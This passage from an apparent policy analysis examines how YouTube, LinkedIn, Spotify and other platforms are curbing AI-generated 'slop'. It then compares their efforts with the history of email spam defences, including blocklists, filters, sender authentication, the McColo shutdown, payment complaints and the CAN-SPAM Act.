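None of this proves that the January removals failed, because there might have been even more slop without them. Outsiders can see that a particular channel is gone, but not whether YouTube as a whole has less slop. *TubeCensus* (2026), which introduces a dataset of channels and their subscriber counts, notes that researchers have lacked a transparent, large-scale way to observe even which creators are on the site. Repeating Kapwing's test on a few dozen fresh accounts every month would take few resources and reveal more than a count of deleted channels.

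### The Google paper on account clusters

In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for groups of related accounts instead of judging videos one at a time. One component links accounts that seem to share an operator, and another looks for signs of synthetic mass production. A language model helps the system keep up with new kinds of spam, and the researchers can adapt it without retraining it in full. If enough linked accounts show the same patterns, the platform can close the whole group.

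This approach suits slop because whether a video is slop can depend on the batch it belongs to. It also makes removal a bigger setback for the producer, who would otherwise lose one channel and carry on with the others. Liu and colleagues report that the system closed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months on "a major Online Video Platform". The clusters averaged 2.6 channels, so most of the operations must have been small.

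They do not name the platform. Jim Louderback, a former head of the online-video conference VidCon, is almost certain that it is YouTube. As of July 2026, Google had not confirmed this, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026).

Google also lists another version of the paper under the same title, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026). Its abstract does not mention deployment or closed channels. It reports a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false positive rate below 0.05%. Even if every candidate were legitimate, the system would wrongly flag no more than about eight a week. One of the two abstracts reports saving about 83 hours of human review, while the other reports saving more than 1,100 hours a week. Outsiders cannot check either version without knowing which channels the system flagged.

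The 130,000 is also small compared with the more than 12 million channels YouTube closed between January and September 2025, according to *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025*, a repost of a Dexerto article. But YouTube attributed the latest quarter's closures to a financial scam from Southeast Asia, so that total is not a count of slop either.

### Payments and viewer surveys

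YouTube has also changed who gets paid. According to Louderback's *Mopping Up YouTube's Slop Flop*, it updated its rule against "mass produced and repetitious content" in July 2025, which many creators took as an attack on slop farms. A year later it specified three kinds of video that cannot earn advertising revenue: repetitive low-quality material, emotionally manipulative material, and AI characters discussing sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」*, 2026).

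From early 2027, new creators will also need a larger audience before they can share in advertising revenue. Louderback reports that the thresholds will double, to 20 million views in 90 days for Shorts and 8,000 hours of viewing a year for longer videos. Producers who open many small channels will have to qualify with each one separately, but the change will not affect channels that already qualify.

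Cutting off payments does not necessarily remove slop from the feed. If YouTube keeps showing advertisements beside a video whose maker it no longer pays, it keeps all the revenue. The Barrett Media writer asks whether YouTube cares more about payouts than about what viewers see. Louderback similarly suggests that YouTube may be improving its 2027 profits in case its parent company's AI investments go badly.

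The viewer surveys are a better sign that YouTube cares about satisfaction. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube began asking some viewers in 2026 to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seemed like AI slop. Earlier, when viewers grew tired of misleading titles, YouTube changed its recommendations to rely less on views and more on likes, dislikes and surveys (YouTube, 2019). An ad-funded platform can therefore decide that some views are not worth having. The new survey has a weakness the old ones lacked, because it relies on viewers to recognise AI, which people often misjudge, and not only to say whether they enjoyed the video.

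### Results on other platforms

In spring 2025, few platforms had rules about paying for AI content. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms. About two-thirds addressed AI content explicitly, but mostly to require disclosure or to apply existing rules on harmful material. By summer 2026 several platforms had gone further and published results:

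| Platform | Reported result | Who counted | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 40% fewer views of slop than a few weeks earlier | LinkedIn | The share of posts that seem AI-written, but not their views |
| Spotify | 75 million tracks removed in 12 months | Spotify | Whether a particular track has gone |
| TikTok | 377,000 videos removed in three months for breaking AI rules | TikTok | The share of slop shown to test accounts |

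Of the three figures, only LinkedIn's concerns what users see. But its head of product, Hari Srinivasan, said when announcing the report button that the definition of slop changes and that users' reports would help tune the company's models. If LinkedIn retrained its classifier during those weeks, part of the fall could come from a change in what it counted as slop. LinkedIn would have to apply one version of the classifier to both periods to rule this out. Repeating Pangram's July 2026 count of AI-written posts on LinkedIn would show whether people were posting less AI text, but it would miss any fall in views that came from LinkedIn ranking slop lower.

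LinkedIn gave up its own "enhance your post" tool, which rewrote users' posts with AI, and replaced it with one that only proofreads, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It also blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day.

Spotify's total of 75 million deleted tracks, which Rogelberg compares with the roughly 100 million on the service, is very large but includes duplicates and bulk uploads of every kind. If someone uploads the same human recording under 50 titles and Spotify deletes 49 of them, the total rises by 49 even though no AI music was removed.

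Pinterest and TikTok give users more control instead. Pinterest has let people limit AI images since October 2025, and told AFP that it did so after users asked for fewer of them. TikTok is testing a similar control in the United States and has automatically labelled more than 3 billion AI videos. An outsider could test either control by opening two accounts and changing the setting on one. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints that TikTok's feed ignores the "not interested" button, which is some reason to doubt that the new control will work. These controls also do nothing for people who never open the settings, including small children.

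X tried to reduce the financial incentive to post low-quality content. In 2026 it banned apps that pay people for posts, which had led bots to flood the site with what its then head of product, Nikita Bier, called "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". It later replaced its own revenue-sharing scheme with one for original content, which requires 500 verified followers and 500,000 views by verified users in 90 days. Pangram estimates that AI was used in nearly half of the posts on X with more than 50 words, and outsiders could repeat that estimate to see whether the share falls.

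### Human creators caught in the clean-ups

YouTube's clean-up has hurt people who make their own videos. Constantin reports that "faceless" creators, who narrate or animate their work without appearing on screen, complain that YouTube's recommendations now favour presenters who show their faces. Nobody outside YouTube, however, can confirm why a given video lost views.

Removing whole clusters of channels also risks removing legitimate businesses. Podcast networks, children's studios and companies that translate videos often run several channels with the same templates, schedules and equipment, as slop operations do. In *THE SLOP PURGE HAS ARRIVED*, Louderback warns such companies to review their production before the system misidentifies them as slop operations. The paper gives an overturn rate below 1%, which could still mean that nearly 500 of the 50,000 cluster removals were overturned.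 That rate counts only successful appeals, so it leaves out wrongly removed owners who never appealed or whose appeals were rejected.

Some creators say that YouTube barely looked at their appeals. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* quotes one whose appeal was rejected within five minutes and another who lost an animation channel with 650,000 subscribers. A Pokémon player lost his channel after someone copied one of his videos and the system mistook his original for the copy. These cases from late 2025 concern automated moderation in general, and not all involve slop.

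Losing a channel costs a human creator much more than it costs a slop producer. Suppose a studio's only channel earns $5,000 a month and is closed by mistake for three months before an appeal succeeds. The studio loses $15,000 and perhaps some of its audience. A slop producer whose channels cost $50 each to set up can replace a closed one the same day. Removal therefore has to be very accurate to hurt slop producers more than the people it is meant to protect, and YouTube bears little of the cost of its mistakes.

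### What prompted the clean-ups

Bad publicity is the motive most clearly linked to particular removals. In December 2025 the Guardian asked YouTube about 150 channels that used cheap AI tools to profit from divisive politics. YouTube's own checks had already caught some of them, but it took down all 150 after the newspaper contacted it, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The research group that found the channels had identified 420 problematic ones across Europe.

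In a similar case in September 2026, the news site Semafor exposed "ghost creators" who made cheap political videos for advertising money. YouTube acted within days against the accounts Semafor had named (Tani and Massara, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*). It closed 20 channels, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«يوتيوب» تشن حملة ضد «صنّاع المحتوى الوهميين» وتغلق 20 قناة* (2026).

News coverage exaggerates this pattern because journalists rarely report on routine removals. If the Google paper describes YouTube, the company closed far more channels without any journalist naming them. Still, if outsiders with no access to YouTube's data can find large slop channels that YouTube has left alone, finding them is probably not the main obstacle to removing them. Publicity is a kind of market force because it threatens a company's reputation, but it only affects channels that somebody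 investigates.

Competition and users' wishes better explain some of the other measures. Pinterest says it was responding to user requests, and LinkedIn depends on recruiters and professionals who need to believe that profiles reflect real people. Hutchinson (2026) concludes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that platforms overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI, based on the number of new restrictions. But nearly all the large platforms changed course within about a year. They may have feared losing users to one another, or they may just have faced the same surge of AI content at the same time.

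The prospect of legal duties probably pushed platforms to label AI content more than to remove it. In July 2026, a month before the EU's marking rules took effect, Meta promised to support a European pact on identifying AI content. The EU rules do not require platforms to delete slop channels or stop paying their owners. YouTube had begun labelling AI content in 2023, well before the rules applied.

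The third premise therefore holds for only some kinds of slop. Platforms act against material that embarrasses them, defrauds them or makes their service less useful for a purpose such as hiring. They have not shown that they lose money on harmless, popular AI cartoons, and Meta's investments suggest that it expects to profit from more AI content.

### Whether subscription services behave differently

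Music services have been stricter than YouTube. In August 2026 Spotify announced that it would tag AI-generated artists and keep them out of its recommendations, while TIDAL has stopped paying royalties on AI tracks. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* attributes the difference to the business model. On a subscription service, every play of an AI track takes money from other artists, whereas on YouTube an extra video adds another place to sell advertising. The article points out that in the same month YouTube began counting a view as soon as a video starts playing, which creators fear will favour videos with enticing thumbnails and little substance.

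The argument is only partly right. Slop on YouTube takes money from other creators too, because viewers who spend an hour on AI cartoons have less time to watch anything else. And a subscription service doesn't lose money directly when AI tracks get plays, because the total it pays in royalties usually stays the same.

A more likely difference is who bears the loss. In music, much of it falls on a few large record companies, whose catalogues Spotify cannot do without. They can see their share of the royalties shrinking and press Spotify to act. On YouTube, the loss is spread over millions of creators, few of whom could harm the platform by leaving.

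Subscriptions do not keep out all low-quality AI content, as the AI novels on Amazon's Kindle Unlimited suggest. Pinterest and Snapchat have restricted AI content even though they depend on advertising. Music services may also be stricter because their listeners are less willing to accept AI. A fairer test would compare how much slop free and paying users hear on the same service, such as Spotify.

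## How email spam was kept out of inboxes

People who expect the market to deal with slop often point to email. An email provider has a stronger motive to act than a video platform, because spam fills its servers and annoys its customers without earning it advertising income. Even so, private defences took decades to build, and they hid spam from users without stopping anyone from sending it.

### Why spam pays

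The price of postage limits paper junk mail. In the late 2000s, a US advertiser paid roughly $250 to $1,000 to print, address and post a thousand items, so reaching a million people cost at least $250,000. Spam-for-hire services charged about $80 to email the same number. A mailing makes money when

sales per million messages > cost per million messages ÷ earnings per sale.

If each sale earns the sender $50, the paper mailing needs 5,000 buyers per million and the email needs two.

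In spring 2008, computer scientists measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions through intermediate machines. The researchers ran several of these and changed the links in spam for an online pharmacy so that they led to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days, the botnet sent nearly 350 million messages with the altered links. About 10,500 visitors who appeared to be real people reached the copy, and 28 of them tried to buy something, or one for every 12 million messages. Their purchases would have totaled $2,732.

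The researchers had tapped only about 1.5% of the botnet, so they put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. Hiring a service to send those 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, about 20 times the likely commission on 28 sales, so they inferred that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. This was one botnet, and 28 buyers are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that some spammers had thin margins and that a modest rise in their costs could hurt them.

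Recipients bear most of the burden. If a tenth of those messages had reached an inbox and each had taken two seconds to delete, people would have spent nearly 20,000 hours deleting them, and the spammers would have taken in about 14 cents for each hour of recipients' time.

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised collected about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore did about $100 of harm for every dollar it brought in, and the global ratio was presumably higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) put spam's ratio of harm to revenue at three times that of car theft. The $20 billion estimate is well below the $50 billion that other writers often cited, and Rao and Reiley note that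 the cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

### Social sanctions

The first defence against spam was other users' disapproval. On the networks of the 1970s and 1980s, early spam was mostly rants and self-promotion. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) describes how users retaliated with pranks, verbal abuse, counter-hacking and even death threats. Some users wanted to leave punishment to the administrators who ran the machines, while others wanted communities to make their rules democratically. On the platform LambdaMOO, users proposed technical changes and voted on them.

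These methods failed against people who did not care what the community thought of them. In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for a US green-card lottery on more than 5,500 boards of Usenet, a discussion network older than the web. They later published a book arguing that the users' code of behaviour had no legal force and that entrepreneurs could ignore it. In 1995 the US government handed NSFNET, a publicly funded part of the internet's backbone, to private companies and lifted its ban on commercial activity.

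### Blocklists

A blocklist is a shared list of computers that have sent spam. When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving server checks the sender's IP address against the list and can refuse the connection before accepting any text. List operators find spammers partly by setting up email addresses that nobody uses, so anything sent there is unsolicited.

The researchers who infiltrated Storm also checked its machines against one such blocklist, which held roughly 4 to 6 million addresses at any time. Of the roughly 41,000 machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders. The list's operators typically added the rest of these within an hour and a half. But a blocklist protects only the providers that use one, and many small mail domains apparently had no effective defence.

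Blocking a computer also stops its owner's legitimate mail. A gentler technique, greylisting, temporarily refuses mail from an unfamiliar source. A proper mail server resends the message a few minutes later, but spam software often doesn't.

### Statistical filters

A statistical filter reads the message itself. Its developers give it a large collection of spam and legitimate mail, and it counts how often each word appears in the two piles. For a new message, the simplest version calculates

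odds of spam = starting odds × (word's frequency in spam ÷ word's frequency in legitimate mail),

and repeats the multiplication for every word.

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. The word "pills" appears in 20% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so it is 40 times as common in spam. A message containing it has odds of 40 to 1, or a 98% chance of being spam. A second message contains both "pills" and "meeting", a word that appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Its odds are only 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A provider that junks everything above 95% would catch the first message and deliver the second. Lowering the threshold to 75% would catch both, but might also junk a pharmacist's legitimate note about a meeting.

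This method adapts without anyone writing new rules, because each click on a "report spam" button adds another example. Spammers responded by misspelling words common in spam and padding their messages with words common in legitimate email. The calculation also wrongly treats words as independent of one another. Later filters therefore added other evidence, such as the links in a message and the sender's past behaviour.

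Providers usually combine these methods. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In October 2008, blocklists and other quick checks removed between 32% and 56% of the provider's spam before the slower content filter ran.

### Sender authentication and the 2024 rules

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a spammer can pose as a bank. Three sender authentication standards address this problem. SPF lets the owner of a domain such as bank.com publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM has the sending server add a digital signature, which the receiver tests against a key the domain has published. DMARC requires the domain verified by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages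 that fail.

Senders had little reason to set up authentication while their mail arrived without it. Google first required every message to a Gmail address to have some form of authentication, and the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023 it announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. From February 2024 they had to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted messages. At the same time, Yahoo made similar changes that also cover AOL accounts.

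Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* and tech360.tv both give these figures. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication in the first 60 days of 2024, which suggests that senders responded.

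These results show that senders complied, but not that spam fell. Google released the figures in October, so 265 billion messages is roughly a billion a day, and some of those must have been legitimate mail from badly configured systems. A spammer can also buy a domain and authenticate it correctly. The main benefit is that a provider can now attach a reputation to a domain and be fairly sure that nobody else is using its name. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025, and mail that breaks the rules now faces temporary or permanent rejection, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

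### Why email postage failed

Economists usually propose charging people for the costs they impose on others. In 2004 Bill Gates of Microsoft proposed a form of postage for email. At a hundredth of a cent per message, someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay less than $2 a year, while the 350 million Storm messages would have cost about $35,000 to send, nearly 13 times the revenue they would have generated.

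Spammers would not have paid the charge themselves. A commentator on CircleID (2008) considered this same rate after the Storm results came out, but dropped the idea because botnets send most spam and the owners of the hijacked computers would have to pay. A machine that sent 100,000 messages a day would cost its owner $10 a day. That might persuade people to secure their computers, but it would first punish many who did not know anything was wrong.

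Postage also works only if nearly everyone joins at once. A provider that refused unstamped mail on its own would cut its customers off from everyone whose provider had not joined, and each provider would need a way to collect tiny payments from all the others. Coyne also gives a political reason. By 2004, most people believed the internet's democratic promise depended on free access. Rao and Reiley warn more generally that proposals to end spam tend to rely on spammers not adapting.

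### The McColo shutdown

Some defenders went after the spammers' equipment. McColo, a hosting company in California, had customers who controlled several of the largest botnets, and complaints to the company achieved nothing. In November 2008 a Washington Post reporter showed evidence from security researchers to the two firms that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off. One of them, Hurricane Electric, did so within an hour of looking into the matter, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*.

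When six botnets lost contact with their controllers, spam fell around the world immediately, by estimates ranging from 5% to 90%. *Another one bytes the dust*, by Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, put the fall at about 60% of attempted deliveries and explained why the estimates varied. Blocklists were already stopping most botnet spam, so anyone who counted only what got past them saw little change. The effect was also uneven. At Clayton's British provider, one check had rejected as many as 900,000 messages in a day before the shutdown because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000.

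McColo briefly came back online four days later through a reseller, and its botnets resumed sending spam until the reseller's own network provider disconnected McColo again. The botnets' owners then moved elsewhere. *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* (Hines, 2009) reported, using figures from Google's Postini division, that spam had returned to its earlier volume by the second half of March 2009. Spam grew by an average of 1.2% a day that quarter, which would nearly triple the volume in 90 days if it compounded. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), which used a security company's data, also found a full recovery.

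The shutdown therefore reduced spam for about four months. But Spamhaus expected the gangs to infect many more computers to replace those they had lost, and assumed that the disconnection had disrupted any police investigation of McColo's customers.

### Following the money to the banks

Spammers could easily replace their servers, so a larger team that included the Storm researchers looked for something harder to replace. They traced the sites advertised in spam and attempted 120 purchases of goods such as herbal remedies, software and replica watches. For 76 of these, they obtained a record of the bank that took the payment. In 2011, they reported that only 13 banks were involved, and that three of them handled payments for the goods in more than 95% of the spam studied. The 95% figure assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its sites, as nearly all of the test purchases suggested.

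A spammer could replace a blocked web address for under a dollar and rent a new server on demand, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted spammers as customers. The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers.

Something close to this followed. Owners of infringed brands made test purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card network, whose rules forbid banks to process such sales. Researchers then tracked what happened once a seller's account went dead:

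| Next attempt to buy from the seller | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through another bank | 69% | 46% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks much more often than they put sellers out of business. The effect was stronger for pirated software, where complainants pursued every new account. There, the next purchase failed in 6 of 16 cases, and one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the software programmes had closed. Changing banks was also expensive, because a bank could keep money it had held back as security, often more than $1 million.

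The sellers learned to avoid test purchases. Some called new customers or demanded a copy of their identity card, which drove away real buyers. One marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how payment firms that served counterfeiters later built systems to screen out investigators and shared blacklists of suspected ones. None of this work measured whether people sent less spam as a result.

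### Who built the defences

Private organisations took almost all of these steps, though often by working together:

| Defence | Who acted | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet sanctions | Users and system administrators | Cooperative |
| Blocklists | List operators and the providers that consult them | Mostly cooperative |
| Statistical filters | Researchers, email providers and filter companies | Mostly commercial |
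| Sender authentication | Engineers who agreed on standards, then Google and Yahoo | Cooperative, then commercial |
| McColo shutdown | Researchers, a journalist and two network companies | Cooperative |
| Payment complaints | Researchers, brand owners, card networks and banks | Commercial, with support from trademark law |

No court or agency ordered McColo's disconnection, and no law made Google write its rules for bulk senders. Government did help indirectly. The US National Science Foundation helped fund both the Storm experiment and the payment study, and without trademark law the card networks would have had little to enforce. Governments also passed anti-spam statutes such as the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, but how much those statutes contributed is a separate question.

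Most of this was market correction by the definition used here, because nobody had a legal duty to do it. But competition between email providers explains only part of it. Rivals also shared lists of bad senders and agreed on common technical standards. Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for several years before the press took an interest.

### Spam in 2026

Email has succeeded against spam in the sense that users see little of it, but people still send a lot. Coyne gives an estimate of 160 billion spam messages a day, nearly half of all email, although she does not name its source. In 2023 Google said that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

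If those figures are right, no more than about 15 million bad messages a day get through. Spread over Gmail's 2.5 billion users, that is one per user every five or six months. Most people would probably say they see more. Google can count a missed message only if it later recognises the message or a user reports it, and many people consider any unwanted newsletter spam.

Sending spam is cheap even when a filter is this good. At the 2008 price of $80 per million messages, a spammer who has 99.9% of them blocked pays $80 for each thousand that arrive, or 8 cents apiece. That is less than a third of what the cheapest paper mailing cost. A spammer who controls a botnet pays much less, and some mail goes to providers with weaker filters than Gmail's. So there is little reason to expect the volume of spam to fall just because users rarely see it.

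AI has made one kind of unwanted email harder to filter. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp increase in promotional messages that flatter recipients by mentioning obscure parts of their work. The senders seem to be asking an AI agent to find 500 writers or YouTubers, write a personal note to each and send it from the sender's own account. A related scam invites authors to submit their books to large book clubs that do not exist.

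Messages of this sort avoid most of the defences described above. They come from a real account, so they pass authentication, and no two are alike, so a filter can't match them to a known campaign. They also use the vocabulary of ordinary correspondence. A batch of 500 is far below Google's threshold for bulk senders, and 20 people could send 10,000 messages in total without any of them reaching it. Sloan describes only one writer's experience, which cannot show how common the practice is. He also says it harms honest senders, because a recipient who has had several fake personal notes is more likely to ignore a sincere one.

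### Lost mail and powerful providers

Filters also block messages that people want. If about 160 billion legitimate emails are sent each day, as Coyne's estimate implies, filters that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would stop 160 million a day. The real rate may be much lower, but a person who misses a job offer or a hospital appointment often never finds out. Clayton's provider sometimes took the cruder step of rejecting all email to a customer who appeared to be under attack by spammers, and it applied its harshest policies to customers of other brands whose email it ran.

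Filtering also favours large companies. Reiley and Rao argue that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email in a few providers. A company with a billion inboxes sees a new spam campaign within minutes and learns from millions of reports, while a small provider has to buy protection or accept more spam. The small provider's customers then have a reason to switch to the large one, which gives it even more data.

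Those few companies can now set conditions for everyone else. A newsletter, charity or public office that wants to reach its readers by email has to follow Google's and Yahoo's rules, which no legislature approved. The City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* advises all senders, whatever their volume, to meet the new requirements. The rules are reasonable, and most recipients are probably glad of them. But a sender whose messages Google rejects by mistake can't reach Gmail users through another provider, because Google decides what enters their inboxes.

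## What anti-spam laws added, and how far the comparison holds

While email providers were building their filters, governments passed laws against spam. The main American law, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004. It lets businesses send marketing email to people who never asked for it if the message doesn't mislead them about its sender or subject, gives a physical address and offers a way to refuse further messages. This is an opt-out rule, whereas the European Union, Australia and later Canada chose opt-in rules, which forbid marketing email unless the recipient has agreed to it.

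### How CAN-SPAM works

Recipients cannot sue under the Act. Enforcement falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, along with the Justice Department, state attorneys general and internet providers. According to Coyne, Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce it. Most penalties are fines, although the Act also created five federal crimes.

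The Act covers only email whose main purpose is commercial. Slawson explains in *Political Spam* (2024) that its drafters left out political messages because they feared a free speech challenge. One Democratic committee has since sent fundraising emails under the name "SOCIAL SECURITY UPDATE".

CAN-SPAM also pre-empts state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except for rules against falsity or deception. States can still apply general laws, such as those on trespass, fraud and computer crime. Congress told the FTC to study some stronger measures, including a national do-not-email registry, an "ADV" label in subject lines, and rewarding informants with at least 20% of the penalty collected. It let the FTC decide whether to create the registry, and the FTC never did.

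### Coyne's case against the Act

Coyne argues that CAN-SPAM made spam legitimate and ended a useful period of experiment. By her count, 36 states had passed anti-spam laws before it. (The Congressional Research Service (2003) counted 35 that July, when nine federal bills were pending.) Twenty-two states required labels such as "ADV", and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial email without prior consent. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the Act's main sponsors, argued that a patchwork of state rules made no sense because email crosses state borders.

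An opt-out rule assumes people can make unwanted marketing unprofitable by refusing it. Coyne objects that this fails when sending costs almost nothing. If 1,000 businesses each send one message and honour every refusal, the recipient still has to deal with 1,000 messages.

The Act ended most of the state experiments, but nobody knows whether they would have worked. Slawson notes that most of the state laws had not been in force long enough to judge, and Coyne accepts that the states might not have found a complete solution. Spammers who ignored CAN-SPAM's mild rules would probably have ignored stricter ones too.

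The most serious loss may have been recipients' right to sue. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, points out that internet providers have little financial reason to pursue spammers, because recipients bear most of the cost. Private suits would have given power to recipients, who had the strongest motive to act. But they would have faced the same three difficulties the Federal Trade Commission described in its report on rewards for informants: finding the spammer, proving responsibility and collecting the money.

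### The push to pre-empt state AI laws

Coyne sees the same pattern in the campaign to override state AI laws. AI companies and business groups now complain of a "patchwork" of rules, as email marketers did before 2003. She warns that permissive federal policy could again replace state experiments.

So far, Congress has not passed an AI equivalent of CAN-SPAM. Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late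 November that none of these measures is a statute, and that the privacy group EPIC argues neither a president nor an agency can override state law this way.

States may still weaken their AI laws without a federal statute forcing them to. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado may have had other reasons, but it had already dropped many of the original requirements when the FTC sought comments.

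The leading bill in Congress now threatens state law less than it did. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. In November, Trahan proposed letting any stricter state law stand. A state law that made platforms label AI videos would probably survive either version, although the task force could still challenge it.

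### Whether spam fell after 2004

The Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) judged the Act effective, citing more than 50 cases and wide compliance by legitimate marketers. In announcing the report, the Federal Trade Commission said that enforcement had deterred spammers and that consumers were receiving less spam than in 2003. But the report itself credits better anti-spam technology for the fall in spam reaching inboxes, and its figures are mixed:

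| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spam as a share of email, according to the filtering company MessageLabs | 63% (December 2003) | 65% (July 2005) |
| Email users annoyed by spam, according to Pew | 77% (February 2004) | 67% (January 2005) |
| Sexual messages as a share of email arriving at one large provider | 23% (early 2004) | 6% (early 2005) |

The MessageLabs figure comes closest to measuring how much spam was sent, and it was slightly higher after the law had been in force for 18 months. Pew ran both of its surveys after the Act took effect, so they don't show a change from before it. The internet provider AOL reported that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003, but better filters would also reduce the amount members received. Slawson cites estimates that spam rose from just over half of all email in 2003 to between 60% and 90% in 2007.

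Filters cannot directly explain the fall in the share of sexual messages, because the provider counted messages before filtering them. From May 2004, an FTC rule made under the Act required senders of sexual messages to put "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT" in the subject line and to keep explicit pictures out of the part of the message that recipients see first. In 2005 one large provider found the label on only a quarter of the sexual messages it analysed. Some senders may have stopped instead of complying, but the share of sexual messages would also have fallen if other kinds of email had grown.

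Most of the FTC's cases under this rule came later, so only the threat of them could have caused the fall. In July 2005 it announced seven cases against companies that had paid other people to send sexual spam. Four settled for more than $1.1 million in total and agreed to monitor the people they paid. By pursuing the companies, the FTC did not have to trace each sender.

### Whether spammers changed their behaviour

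Most spammers ignored the law. The email security company MX Logic randomly sampled 10,000 spam messages every week in 2004 and found that 97% broke it, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005). Compliance was 0.54% in July and peaked at 7% in December. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reports that in a later year compliance never reached 1%.

Businesses with a reputation to protect were more likely to comply. In 2005 FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers and found that all offered a way to opt out and 89% honoured requests. The law therefore gave people some control over marketing from known shops, but not over the anonymous bulk mail that made up most spam.

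Kigerl's study covers the longest period, with about 5.5 million spam messages from March 1998 to November 2013. The monthly totals show no obvious break when CAN-SPAM took effect in 2004 or when the FTC added rules in 2008. More trials and convictions in a month predicted less spam the next month, but fines made no measurable difference. News reports of spammers being detained were associated with more spam, while more total days in detention were associated with less. Kigerl suggests that very short detentions make the punishment look trivial.

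These results are suggestive at best. The journal version, *Deterring Spammers*, tested 13 measures of enforcement. Even if none had any effect, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one would appear to, assuming the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Spam also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the courts, such as the McColo shutdown.

The finding on fines is plausible, since many spammers earn a lot. Suppose a spammer makes $500,000 a year and has a 5% chance each year of a $275,000 fine, roughly the average in the four settlements over sexual spam. The expected cost is $13,750 a year, less than 3% of income, which the spammer could treat as a business expense more easily than a prison sentence.

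Prosecutions may also have moved spam abroad. *Email spam origins* (2018) found that more CAN-SPAM trials and media attention predicted less spam with links to the United States, especially through American domain names. Spammers could produce this result by registering domains in another country and sending just as much spam. Coyne cites a 10% rise in the overseas spam that AOL saw in 2004 as an early sign of such a shift.

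### Opt-in laws abroad

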